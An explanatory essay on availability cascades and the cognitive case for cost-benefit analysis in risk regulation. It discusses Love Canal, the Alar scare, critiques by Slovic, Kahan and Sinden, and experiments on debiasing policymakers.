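The main example in the article is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. The Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into it between 1942 and 1953, covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the school board for $1. A school and more than 200 houses were later built in the area. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and local newspapers began to report that residents were afraid for their health.

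According to Kuran and Sunstein, the fear soon exceeded what the evidence supported. Tests found carcinogens in basements at low levels that EPA did not consider threatening. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went door to door to organise protests and later took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and wanted to move pregnant women and children under two. Other residents asked why their health mattered less. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to relocate 239 families.

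In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Scientists had not yet reviewed the study, which they later discredited. The same month, residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but its findings had no noticeable influence. Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up hazardous waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argue that much smaller sums spent on diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year.

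They also wrote that nobody had proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone, "assuming" that the contamination had occurred at all. There is little reason to doubt that it had. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, call the landfill one of the most seriously contaminated waste sites in the country. The air in the homes nearest the landfill had the highest levels of two of the chemicals they discuss.

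The later evidence on deaths is more reassuring. Gensburg and colleagues followed 6,181 former residents and found 725 deaths from 1979 to 1996, about 4% more than expected from death rates in the state outside New York City. The margin of error ran from 4% fewer deaths to 12% more, so the result is compatible with no extra deaths or with several dozen. Deaths from heart attacks were 39% above the state's rate but no higher than in the surrounding county. Deaths from injuries, including suicides and car accidents, were 41% higher than expected overall and almost twice as high as expected among women. The researchers could not tell whether chemicals, stress or chance was responsible.

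Cancer was no more common than expected either. In *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009) counted 304 cases, 5% fewer than expected from state rates. Bladder and kidney cancers were over 40% more common than expected, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the difference. They also fault the early chromosome study for using volunteers and having no control group. A better study compared residents with people from another neighbourhood and found no excess of abnormal chromosomes.

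The evidence about babies is more worrying. According to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, one study found that 11.1% of homeowners' babies near the canal had a low birth weight, against 4.8% in the comparison group, and 12.1% had serious birth defects, against 6.2%. But Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* reports that a panel of scientists had found an earlier survey of residents' health "literally impossible to interpret". The Sun Journal (2004) reported that state researchers later traced about 75% of Love Canal births from 1960 to 1982 but had no records of other births from those years to compare them with.

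Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, points out that many of the residents were still young when the follow-up ended in 1996. The evacuation also ended most people's exposure by 1980, so normal death rates afterwards do not show that staying would have been safe. The evidence suggests that the worst fears were wrong, but it does not support Kuran and Sunstein's claim that the follow-up studies found nothing abnormal.

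### Alar

In 1989 the public became alarmed about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About 1% of it was UDMH, which had caused tumours in rodents at high doses. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used early test results to estimate that 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer, or about 1 in 4,200 of those exposed. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the estimate against a backdrop of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group had planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that ordinary consumers could not avoid it.

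EPA put the risk from Alar at 1 in 111,000, but by then stores and schools were removing apples. One caller to a poison-control centre or doctor's office asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of the year. EPA later lowered its estimate to 1 in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge in a footnote that David Rall and Philip Landrigan still defended the science behind the scare.

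Kuran and Sunstein suspect that the withdrawal of Alar would have failed any cost-benefit test, but they do not do the calculation, and their figures do not settle the question. The environmental group's estimate implies that about 20 to 26 million children were exposed. At EPA's final figure of 1 in 250,000, about 80 to 100 of them would develop cancer. If a third of these cancers were fatal, preventing those deaths would be worth roughly $300 million at $10 million per statistical life, before discounting. If the United Nations panel was right, the benefit would be zero. The cost of an orderly withdrawal is also unclear, because the panic caused much of the growers' losses. The group exaggerated the risk about sixty times by EPA's figure, but a ban could still have been worthwhile.

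### Do alarm campaigns do more harm than good?

Wilson and Fuchs (2009), in *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation*, argue that environmental scares have done more good than harm. They credit such campaigns with the ban on the insecticide DDT, the Oil Pollution Act that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Superfund. Wilson and Fuchs also argue that it is sensible to judge a danger by past cases of harm when there is no better data. In their view, campaigns also push Congress past partisan resistance and stop debates from dragging on until scientists are certain, which they may never be.

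This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a law must be bad because it began with a scare. Kuran and Sunstein don't think this, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. The two articles disagree about how often cascades go wrong, but neither measures it. Wilson and Fuchs count Superfund as a success, while Kuran and Sunstein treat it as a costly mistake. Kuran and Sunstein also chose their cases because they illustrated the theory well, and they joke that they are exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic.

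### What Kuran and Sunstein would change

Kuran and Sunstein wanted to make government harder to stampede without making it deaf to the public. They proposed several changes:

- A committee in Congress would compare risks across all areas, with power over both laws and budgets.
- Agencies would have to analyse costs and benefits, and outside scientists would review their evidence, anonymously if necessary.
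- OIRA would gain power over which risks agencies tackle, as well as over the costs of their rules. If that proved impossible, a group like Breyer's could do the job.
- A public website, preferably under private management, would give the best estimates of different risks. It would also publish anonymous opinion polls next to ordinary ones, so that people could see how many others privately shared their doubts.
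- Courts would strike down rules whose costs were grossly out of proportion to their benefits, unless a statute required them.

Kuran and Sunstein also cautiously supported laws that let producers sue people who knowingly spread falsehoods about their products, though they admitted these might discourage true warnings. They gave public values more weight than Breyer did. They thought that people who have the facts right may reasonably object more to one risk than to another of the same size.

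Kuran and Sunstein's own account of Love Canal gives reason to doubt that better information would be enough to contain a scare. The governor's panel reviewed the evidence in 1980, when the story was in the news almost every day, and its findings changed nothing. Kuran and Sunstein think that earlier, well-publicised reviews might have contained the scare, and that their proposed committee in Congress might have kept Superfund smaller. But the committee's members would have faced the same frightened voters as the rest of Congress.

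## How is the analysis supposed to correct these errors, and are they all errors?

In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), Sunstein listed six errors people make about risks and argued that cost-benefit analysis counteracts each of them. He hoped that officials would decide better if they had to look at certain facts first. The analysis cannot calm frightened voters, and he never claimed that it could. Some critics agree about the errors but doubt that putting a price on lives does much to correct them. Others think that many of the public's fears are not errors.

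### Six problems and their remedies

Availability bias is the simplest case. An official who judges a danger by the cases that come to mind will overrate it after a week of headlines. An analyst instead has to estimate how many people the hazard kills or injures each year, and how many of those deaths and injuries the rule would prevent. These estimates come from death certificates, accident reports or laboratory studies, so repeated news coverage doesn't change them.

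Reviewing the evidence also helps counter availability cascades. A careful analyst counts each study once, however many people have cited it. A compulsory analysis may protect officials who privately doubt the danger, because they can point to a figure they had to produce, which is easier than volunteering an unpopular opinion.

The next problem Sunstein identifies is that people have the benefits of a rule "on screen" but not its costs. When a government bans a pesticide, people picture the illnesses the ban will prevent but seldom think of higher vegetable prices. The remedy is to list both the costs and the benefits. In a later review essay, *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, Sunstein (2005) suggests that people tend to weigh the two without prompting once they can see both.

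People also overlook what a rule does to the rest of the system. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked volunteers to improve the lives of people in a computer-simulated region. Most made things worse because they fixed one problem at a time and did not see the side effects. An analyst is supposed to look for new dangers that a rule creates and subtract them from its benefits. Marisam (2014), in *Virtue Analysis*, gives the example of a fuel-economy standard. Under OMB's guidance, the agency should count both the environmental gain and any loss of safety if carmakers save fuel by changing a car's safety features.

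A fifth problem comes from judging cases in isolation. When psychologists ask about one cause at a time, people tend to offer more money to protect dolphins than to check farm workers for skin cancer. People who see both causes together tend to put the farm workers first. Cost-benefit analysis makes different rules easier to compare by expressing their effects in the same units.

The last problem is strong emotion, which leads to probability neglect. Here the remedy is to multiply the harm by its probability.

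Some of these remedies work less well in government than in theory. Analysts have no procedure for deciding which side effects to look for, and Dörner's volunteers failed because they didn't think of side effects. The remedy for considering risks in isolation is also only partly in place. OIRA reviews rules one at a time, so an agency mostly compares its draft with other ways of reducing the same hazard and seldom has to show what the same money could do about a different one.

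Sunstein wants these steps to lead to more regulation where people worry too little. An agency should be embarrassed by a high death count if it has done nothing, or by a low one if it has done too much. He cites Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar who used cost-benefit analysis to argue for aggressive controls on greenhouse gases. OIRA began a similar effort in 2001, sending agencies "prompt letters" that suggested where they should act, though agencies could ignore them. One of the earliest urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labelling trans fats in food.

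### Two rules at the same price

An example shows which part of the procedure corrects the errors. Suppose again that two rules each cost $200 million a year, but that this time we have records of past deaths. One rule addresses a vivid hazard, a type of explosion that has happened twice in the past 50 years and killed 100 people each time. The other addresses a dull hazard, a lung disease that kills 2,000 people every year.

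| | Vivid hazard | Dull hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths a year, from records | 4 | 2,000 |
| Share of deaths the rule prevents | one half | one tenth |
| Lives saved a year | 2 | 200 |
| Benefit at $10 million a life | $20 million | $2 billion |
| Cost | $200 million | $200 million |
| Benefit minus cost | −$180 million | $1.8 billion |
| Cost per life saved | $100 million | $1 million |

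Now suppose that the second explosion happened last month and the official in charge thinks another is likely every year. The rule would save 50 lives a year, worth $500 million, and easily pass. This official has followed the same procedure, with the same $10 million per life, and still reached the wrong answer. The error disappears only when someone looks up how often explosions have happened, because the calculation itself doesn't correct a bad estimate.

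Two explosions are too few to estimate the rate reliably. But even if the true rate were three times the recorded rate, the rule would save only six lives a year, worth $60 million.

The value of a statistical life hardly matters here, because the rule for the dull hazard passes at any value above $1 million and the rule for the vivid hazard fails at any value below $100 million. Deciding which rule is the better buy requires no such value, since one saves 200 people and the other saves two for the same money. Sunstein often makes this kind of comparison. In the 2005 essay he asks whether a nation that can save a thousand lives for $10 million shouldn't do that instead of funding a similarly priced programme that saves one or two.

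### Does the argument support a price on life?

In *On the Cognitive Argument for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Andreas Christiansen (2018) thinks that Sunstein combined two separate arguments. The first supports finding out how large the risks are and which costs people have overlooked. Christiansen accepts it, because a false belief about a risk is plainly an error. The second is supposed to show that governments should convert every effect into money and use a similar value for each life. Its premise is that governments now spend very different sums to save a life, and that this must be a mistake. Christiansen denies that spending different sums is a mistake in reasoning.

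Sunstein considers two grounds for calling unequal spending per life saved an error. The first is that people reason badly if they defeat their own aims. Suppose a government spends $20 million for each life it saves from terrorism and $2 million for each life it saves on the roads. If its only aim is to save as many people as possible, it has made a mistake, because it could save more by moving money to the roads. But it may also care about protecting citizens from murder, and the extra money serves that aim. The second ground is that governments should treat like cases alike. This supports Sunstein's case only if the two deaths are alike in every way that matters, and many people would say that a murder and a fatal skid on ice are not.

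Christiansen is right that unequal spending does not by itself prove an error, but the larger the gap, the more likely an error is. By Breyer's figures, one rule on hazardous waste cost 42,000 times as much per life saved as a rule on cabin fires in aircraft. It is hard to think of a value that would justify that gap, so it is more likely that nobody had compared the two rules. Officials can find out by comparing the figures and asking whether anyone wants to defend the difference. They can do this without putting a price on life, because they need only the cost of each rule and the number of lives it saves.

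A government does have to limit how much its rules can cost per life saved, though. If it rejects a rule at $100 million per life and accepts one at $1 million, it has valued saving a life at somewhere between the two. An official price makes that judgment public and makes it harder for two agencies to use very different values without noticing. These are good reasons to have a price, but they concern consistency and openness more than availability bias or probability neglect.

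### Does bias come back through the price?

The government's dollar value for a statistical life comes from the same public whose judgment Sunstein distrusts. In the early 2000s, EPA used a figure of about $6.1 million, based mostly on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

The value of a life used in cost-benefit analysis can reflect the same errors about danger that the analysis is supposed to correct. Suppose workers who know they face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death get an extra $600 a year for it, which implies a value of $6 million a life. If they think the risk is 1 in 20,000, they will accept $300, and an analyst who uses the true risk will calculate $3 million. If a recent accident has convinced them that the risk is 1 in 2,000, they will demand $3,000, and the analyst will calculate $30 million.

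This does less harm than one might expect when comparing hazards, because a single price per life raises or lowers all the benefits together. At $3 million a life, the rule for the vivid hazard is worth $6 million and the rule for the dull one $600 million. At $30 million, they are worth $60 million and $6 billion. At either price, the rule for the vivid hazard fails the cost-benefit test and the rule for the dull one passes.

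Using a separate price for each hazard is more dangerous. Suppose frightened survey respondents valued each death from an explosion at $133 million, the figure per cancer that the gruesome description produced in Sunstein's arsenic experiment. The rule for the vivid hazard would then be worth $266 million and would pass the cost-benefit test.

This is awkward for Sunstein, who thinks that in principle the values should follow people's own preferences and so differ from risk to risk. He regards the obstacles to this as practical. But setting values that way would bring the public's errors back into the analysis along with its preferences, while using one number for all risks is cruder but excludes both.

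Income also affects these figures. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, two leading opponents of cost-benefit analysis, stress that people with few choices may accept dangerous work for very little. Sunstein mentions studies in which non-union workers received little or nothing extra for risk, and black workers received much less than white workers. He concedes that governments should protect the poor even when they can't pay much for safety. But measuring people's welfare directly is difficult, so he would have regulators depart from the standard method only in compelling cases. EPA's 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions based the value of lives on willingness to pay and gave no extra weight to the poor. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, the philosopher Broome finds this kind of valuation indefensible and argues that nobody can avoid comparing one person's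 wellbeing with another's. Better reasoning would not remove this problem, because poor people who understand a risk perfectly still have less money to spend on avoiding it.

### Dread, control and fairness

Everything so far assumes that it is a mistake to worry more about the explosion than the lung disease. Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who conducted the 1978 study of causes of death, doubts this. He thinks experts mostly count deaths, while ordinary people also object more to a risk if they dread it, if they cannot control it, or if it falls on people who gain nothing from it. Slovic calls this a "rival rationality" and thinks governments should respect it.

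Ackerman and Heinzerling apply the idea to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people. In a typical year around that time, about 30,500 Americans died by suicide and 43,500 on the roads. Ackerman and Heinzerling think the country was right not to let such numbers determine its response. They make the same point about X-rays, which worry people less than pesticides do, partly because patients agree to have them.

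In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected papers, Sunstein (2001) replies that Slovic's own research undermines the idea of a rival rationality, because so much of it shows people getting plain facts wrong. For example, they think that homicides outnumber suicides and that accidents kill more people than disease. Slovic had also compared toxicologists with the public on statements such as "There is no safe level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent", and Sunstein treats many of the public's answers as bad science. He also complains that Slovic says too little about how fears spread from person to person. This matters because a fear that spread through such a cascade may not be a considered view about fairness.

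Both can be partly right, since a person may overestimate a risk and also have good reasons to dislike it. An experiment can partly separate the two. If people simply regard a death from nuclear waste as three times as bad as other deaths, they should pay three times as much to prevent it at every level of risk. They should still pay about ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. If dread makes them neglect probability, they should pay less than ten times as much to remove the larger risk.

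Sandman's study of nuclear waste and radon found evidence of both error and reasonable concern. People were more alarmed by nuclear waste than by radon, as Slovic would expect. But they also ignored a tenfold difference in the risk from nuclear waste, which concern for fairness or control can't explain. The study is only a rough test because it measured how threatened people felt, not what they would pay.

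### How much could these values be worth?

In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Sunstein recommended break-even analysis as a way to include benefits like dignity without letting them decide everything. The agency would ask whether they could plausibly make up the difference between a rule's costs and its measurable benefits.

In the example of the explosion and the lung disease, the costs of the rule for the vivid hazard exceed its benefits by $180 million a year, or $90 million for each death it prevents. A defender of the rule would have to say that a death in an explosion is ten times as bad as a death from lung disease. Some people might pay more to prevent a dreaded death, but paying ten times as much seems hard to justify.

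The defender can also count the fear itself. If the rule reassured 340 million Americans, it would break even as long as the reassurance was worth 53 cents a year to each of them. Sunstein admits in *Probability Neglect* that fear is a real harm, even when the danger is slight. He would rather reduce it with information, but he accepts that a government may sometimes have to act when information doesn't work. This is a large concession, since fear spread over a whole country can outweigh almost any difference in the number of deaths, and a rule might then pass *because* people had neglected probability. Officials would need good evidence that the rule would calm people. That is far from certain, and new precautions can also convince people that the danger is serious.

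Marisam sees other ways to misuse the method. Sunstein's examples all treat values as benefits of a rule, but a rule can also harm them. A path that lets people in wheelchairs reach a beautiful landscape may spoil it, and there is no agreed way to weigh access against beauty. Agencies also lack clear limits on which values they may invoke, so one administration could cite dignity to support rules it wants and the next could cite self-control to oppose rules it dislikes. Marisam suggests that OIRA could write a list of permitted values or develop one case by case.

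### Do fears express a view of the good society?

Slovic later joined Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and John Gastil in a more radical criticism. Their *Fear of Democracy* (2005) argues that Sunstein overlooks "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit one's picture of how society should work. The paper draws on earlier work that sorts people by whether they prefer hierarchy or equality and whether they prefer individual or collective solutions. People who value hierarchy and free markets tend to think industry is safe, while people who see business as a source of inequality tend to think industry is dangerous.

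This explains why beliefs about quite different risks go together, which the availability heuristic does not. Americans who doubt global warming, for example, also tend to think nuclear power is safe. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 79% of liberal Democrats believed that humans were warming the planet, but only 15% of conservative Republicans did. Worse reasoning on one side would not explain the pattern, because that side would then disagree with scientists about everything, and it doesn't.

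In an experiment on this published in 2017, Kahan and other colleagues showed people the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the raw counts make the cream look good. Fewer than half of the people got this right, and those who were good with numbers did better.

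Other people saw the same kind of table, relabelled to show whether crime had fallen in cities that restricted guns, and this time politics strongly affected their answers. Liberals with good number skills usually got the answer right when the data favoured gun control, but those skills helped them much less when the data did not. Conservatives showed the reverse pattern. The most numerate people therefore disagreed the most, though we would expect them to disagree the least if the problem were hasty thinking.

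Kahan and colleagues conclude that when experts overrule public fears, they correct factual errors but also cut the law off from the public's ideas about what society should be like. Sunstein answered in 2006 that cultural cognition is largely a result of the ordinary limits of human reasoning, so the beliefs it produces deserve no special respect. He had argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". In their 2006 rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic still held that a democracy cannot simply dismiss such beliefs. But they admitted some ambivalence and said they had overstated their case if they seemed to want the law to respect every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

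That admission largely supports Sunstein on the question of principle. Suppose someone wants to close a factory because its fumes cause cancer, and then learns that they don't. If they no longer want it closed, their demand rested on a mistaken belief, and the government did not wrong them by ignoring it. If they still want it closed because they dislike big business, their demand reflects a value, but they should argue for it openly because the factory's owners and workers are entitled to hear the real reason.

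How often people would change their minds is an empirical question. Experiments published in 2007 by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues suggest that people can become more open to evidence against their side, and that opponents then move closer on policy. Culture also doesn't shape views of every risk. In work from 2015, Kahan found no cultural divide among Americans over artificial sweeteners, mobile-phone radiation or genetically modified food. On those topics, people who knew more science agreed more with the scientists, as Sunstein's account predicts. The cultural account fits climate change, guns and nuclear power better.

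Kahan's research challenges Sunstein's remedy more than his principle. Experts have cultural commitments too, and skill with numbers did not protect people from bias in the gun experiment. A group of insulated experts who shared one outlook could all make the same mistake and defend it skilfully. But in a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan suggests that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that talk of costs and benefits helps people avoid a fight over whose way of life the law endorses. This political argument for cost-benefit analysis would hold even if the analysis corrected no errors.

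### What if the numbers can come out anywhere?

Amy Sinden, a law professor, makes a different objection in *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite* (2004). Sunstein says that cost-benefit analysis makes decisions more rational and shows the public the government's reasons. Sinden replies that it can do neither unless it produces a meaningful answer, and that Sunstein's own case study, of an EPA rule on arsenic in drinking water, shows that it may not. Sunstein found that reasonable people could put the rule's benefits anywhere from $13 million to $3.4 billion a year. The cost was roughly $200 million, so the benefits could have been anywhere from 7% of the cost to 17 times the cost.

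Sinden argues that if experts can defend any figure in such a range, the outcome will favour whoever can hire the best-credentialed economist. Other people won't be able to follow the argument, because the important choices will be hidden among technical assumptions. She admits that every legal standard is somewhat vague, but she worries that the numbers in a cost-benefit analysis look scientific, so people trust them more than they should.

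Sunstein argued in an essay the following year that the analysis does not supply definite answers but can help show which risks are serious. Whether that is enough depends on the rule. Sinden is right about arsenic, because the estimated benefits ranged from far below the cost to far above it. In the explosion and lung disease example, the estimate of lives saved would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to change either verdict. Researchers could settle much of this dispute by checking how often the range of benefits in real analyses includes the cost. If it usually does, the analysis can rarely justify overruling a public panic, and whoever picks the assumptions will determine the result.

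Sinden prefers other standards that Congress has often used, such as a feasibility standard, under which an agency makes an industry cut pollution as far as it technically and financially can. This avoids arguments about the price of a life, and it may be harder for lobbyists to manipulate. But it does little to correct the errors that concern Sunstein. An agency could impose the strictest feasible limit on a hazard without ever finding out that it kills only two people a year.

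### Who should decide?

In objecting to Breyer at the 1994 hearing, Biden argued that Americans have no doubt that coal dust kills more people than nuclear power, but still fear a reactor more. He said they also know that more children would live if hospitals spent less on the last months of old people's lives, but have decided to spend the money on the elderly anyway. Biden thought it arrogant of experts to assume that seeing a cost-benefit analysis would change Americans' values.

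On Biden's account, people know the facts and have chosen to accept more deaths for the sake of something else. This differs from saying that the public is wise about risk. Sunstein usually answers that when people are wrong about the facts, governments should follow the evidence and try to educate them. That doesn't answer the objection if people already have the facts right.

Surveys could show whether people know the truth about coal. Slovic's finding that people think homicides outnumber suicides is a reason to be wary of confident claims about what the public knows, but people may be right about coal even if they are wrong about suicide. A fair test would give voters the best estimates for two hazards, check that they understood and believed them, and then ask which rule they wanted. If most still chose the stricter nuclear rule, Sunstein's own principle would support their choice, because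 it would express a value rather than a factual mistake.

Elected politicians have not given a consistent answer either. In 1995 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required most major health, safety and environmental rules to pass a cost-benefit test, but its Senate counterpart fell two votes short of overcoming a filibuster. In 1996 Congress told EPA to weigh costs and benefits for drinking water. That same year it passed a law on pesticide residues in food that, according to Sinden, rules out such weighing and demands a "reasonable certainty" of no harm. A president's order cannot override such a law.

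The democratic objection also depends on how much power the analysis has. Sunstein distinguishes three versions, in which agencies must obey the result, need a good reason to depart from it, or just consider it along with everything else. Biden's complaint is strongest against the first version, because agencies would have to follow the calculation even if voters understood it and disagreed. It is weak against the third, which lets elected leaders choose the rule for explosions over the rule for lung disease as long as they know that 198 more people would die each year as a result.

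## Does carrying out a cost-benefit analysis make judgment less biased?

For about twenty years after Sunstein proposed the cognitive argument, nobody seems to have tested it. Chen and Libgober checked 422 publications that cite his 2000 article and found none that examined whether cost-benefit analysis makes people less biased. They then ran three experiments, in which a short calculation reduced some biases. But they did not test availability bias or probability neglect, and no later experiment seems to have done so.

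### Three experiments on members of the public

Chen and Libgober recruited Americans online, in samples that roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each experiment dealt with a different bias:

- *Framing* (1,975 people). Respondents chose between two programmes against a deadly disease, one with a certain result and one that was a gamble. In Tversky and Kahneman's original version of this problem, the disease threatens 600 people and the safe programme saves 200 of them, which is the same as letting 400 die. People are more willing to gamble when the question mentions deaths.
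- *Party loyalty* (4,679 people). Respondents said whether they supported a highway bill. The researchers attributed it at random to the respondent's own party or to the other one.
- *Insensitivity to scale* (1,171 people). Respondents said whether they supported spending public money on a crop insurance scheme that would create either 500 or 2,500 jobs.

Some respondents did a short calculation before they chose. For the highway bill, they stated what they would pay to shorten one trip by half an hour, then multiplied this by 10 billion, the number of trips, and subtracted the $15 billion cost. Someone who would pay $2 would calculate a net benefit of $5 billion, and someone who would pay $1 would calculate a net loss of $5 billion. The instructions left respondents free to ignore the result.

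Other respondents explained their view in a few sentences, much as US law has required agencies to give reasons for their rules since 1946. Some people did both tasks and some did neither. Those who had not done the calculation before choosing did it afterward, so that the extra work would not cause more people to drop out of one group than another.

On average, the calculation cut the effect of the party label from 29.7 to 18.8 percentage points and the framing effect from 28.3 to 18.8 points. People were also 5.3 points more responsive to the number of jobs, but this could easily be chance. Written reasons had almost no effect on party loyalty and no clear effect on framing. They seemed to help more with responsiveness to the number of jobs, with an improvement of 10.1 points that was on the edge of statistical significance.

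These averages mix people who did one task with people who did both. The table separates them. (The figures marked "about" follow from the published averages.)

| Change in support, in percentage points | Neither task | Calculation only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party backs the bill, not the other party | 30.4 | 18.1 | about 29 | 19.8 |
| Question mentions deaths, not lives saved (support for the gamble) | 26.8 | 24.8 | 30.5 | 12.9 |
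| Scheme creates 2,500 jobs, not 500 | −5.0 | about 0 | 5.9 | 10.8 |

In the first two rows, a smaller number means less bias. In the third, a larger number is better, at least if people care about jobs.

The calculation alone did almost nothing to reduce the framing effect. But agencies have to give reasons anyway, so it is more useful to compare giving reasons alone with doing both tasks. Adding the calculation reduced the party effect by about 9 points and the framing effect by almost 18. This result is fairly favorable to Sunstein's view, although a party label still moved support by 20 points among people who did both tasks.

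The jobs experiment is the most relevant to probability neglect, because both errors involve reacting too weakly to a number, but it is also the least conclusive. Chen and Libgober chose a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point effect. They estimated an effect of 5.3 points, with a margin of error from about −5 to 16, so the calculation may have helped a lot or not at all. The difference between the calculation and written reasons could also be due to chance.

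Many respondents got the arithmetic wrong, failing to work out, for example, that if one new job is worth $10,000 to them, 500 jobs are worth $5 million. Wrong calculations reduced the biases from framing and party loyalty about as much as correct ones did, perhaps because thinking briefly about costs and benefits was enough. For the bias involving the number of jobs, only correct calculations seemed to help. The groups were too small to be sure, but this makes sense because someone who multiplies wrongly still doesn't know how much larger the benefit is.

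### What the experiments leave out

Looking up how often something happens is the step that corrects availability bias, but nobody in these experiments had to do it. The question gave respondents the number of trips or jobs and the cost.

The experiments also provide little evidence about fear. Highways and crop insurance don't frighten many people. The disease problem involves deaths and probabilities, but it doesn't test for probability neglect, because Chen and Libgober varied only the wording and not the probabilities.

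Two later studies come close to filling the gap, but neither tests cost-benefit analysis. Salas Velasco (2024), in *Debiasing the availability heuristic in student loan decision‑making*, ran a randomized experiment on availability bias in personal borrowing. *Debiasing Policymakers* (2024) describes a randomized trial of a behavioural economics course for policymakers.

The respondents were also ordinary citizens rather than officials. Chen and Libgober cite political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of hundreds of paired experiments on elites and the public. The size of the effect differed between the two groups in only 12% of the pairs, and its direction in only 2%. So officials may well respond as the public did, but testing them directly would be better.

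### Giving officials the numbers

The closest test on real officials is Toma and Bell's (2022) survey of 191 US federal government employees, *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*. Each official read about six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which each programme would be worth funding. The descriptions specified how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved its final aim or just a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement that lead one person in 100 to join a health group.

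These officials were willing to pay only about twice as much for ten times the impact, whereas valuing programmes in proportion to their impact would mean paying ten times as much. They responded even less to the difference between a final aim and a step towards it, which is the closest thing in the study to a probability.

Toma and Bell then tried two aids: a calculator that showed the yearly cost per person helped, and a display of two versions of a programme side by side. Officials valued a programme with ten times the impact about 3.4 times as much when they used the calculator, and about 3.9 times as much when they saw the side-by-side display. Both aids displayed the same facts in a new way, so the change in officials' answers can't be explained by good reasons they may have to value a programme for something other than its impact.

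Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials put on weak programmes. Valuations of the most effective programmes stayed about the same. If this also holds for regulation, cost-benefit analysis may do more to prevent overspending on small dangers than to increase spending on large ones.

Officials who had used the calculator or the side-by-side display also lost the benefit when they later judged programmes without one. This supports Sunstein's preference for a permanent procedure over a lesson that officials might forget.

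These results call for caution because only 13% of the invited officials completed the survey, and many worked closely with evidence. The programmes were hypothetical and offered benefits instead of protection from frightening dangers. The officials were also given the cost per person already calculated. This is realistic for an agency head who reads a summary by the agency's economists, but the survey didn't test whether those economists would calculate the figure correctly after a scare.

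Officials seem to pay little attention to how reliable a figure is. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) asked 1,713 local government employees to compare invented programmes for problems such as evictions and youth crime. The employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme when the evidence came from a randomized experiment instead of a focus group, and that difference could be due to chance.

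A large effect even made officials think the evidence behind it was better. A fall in the eviction rate from 6% to 4.5% can be described as a drop of 1.5 percentage points or of 25%. Officials were over ten points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they saw the percentage change rather than the change in percentage points. Presenting costs as a cost-benefit ratio made little difference.

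Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, so the exact figures may not apply to officials in general. But the pattern casts doubt on the cognitive argument. If a scare has inflated an estimate of how many lives a rule would save, an official may find the estimate more convincing because it is so high. Someone has to check the evidence for the estimate before it reaches the official.

### When having to justify a decision backfires

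Cost-benefit review also makes officials defend their numbers to OIRA. This might make them more careful, but it might also lead them to say what the reviewer wants to hear. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know, and when they are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. When people don't know what their audience thinks, they can't take the easy option of agreeing with it, so they have to consider what objections it might raise.

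American cost-benefit review only partly meets these conditions. Agency staff know from the start that OIRA will read their work, which should make them careful. But OIRA works for the president, whose views on a rule are often public. If the agency's head has already promised to act, the staff also have an earlier decision to defend.

Even the right kind of accountability won't reduce bias if people think harder but still can't think of a better method. Cost-benefit analysis gives them one. This may be why doing the calculation and writing down reasons reduced framing effects much more together than either did alone, though the evidence that they strengthen each other is weak.

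Accountability can also encourage too much caution. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, list studies in which accountability made people avoid risk and uncertainty indiscriminately or stick to failing plans. In other studies, it made people's probability estimates more accurate and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously. Regulators may be prone to the harmful effects because they will probably face more blame for a disaster than for an expensive rule that prevented very little.

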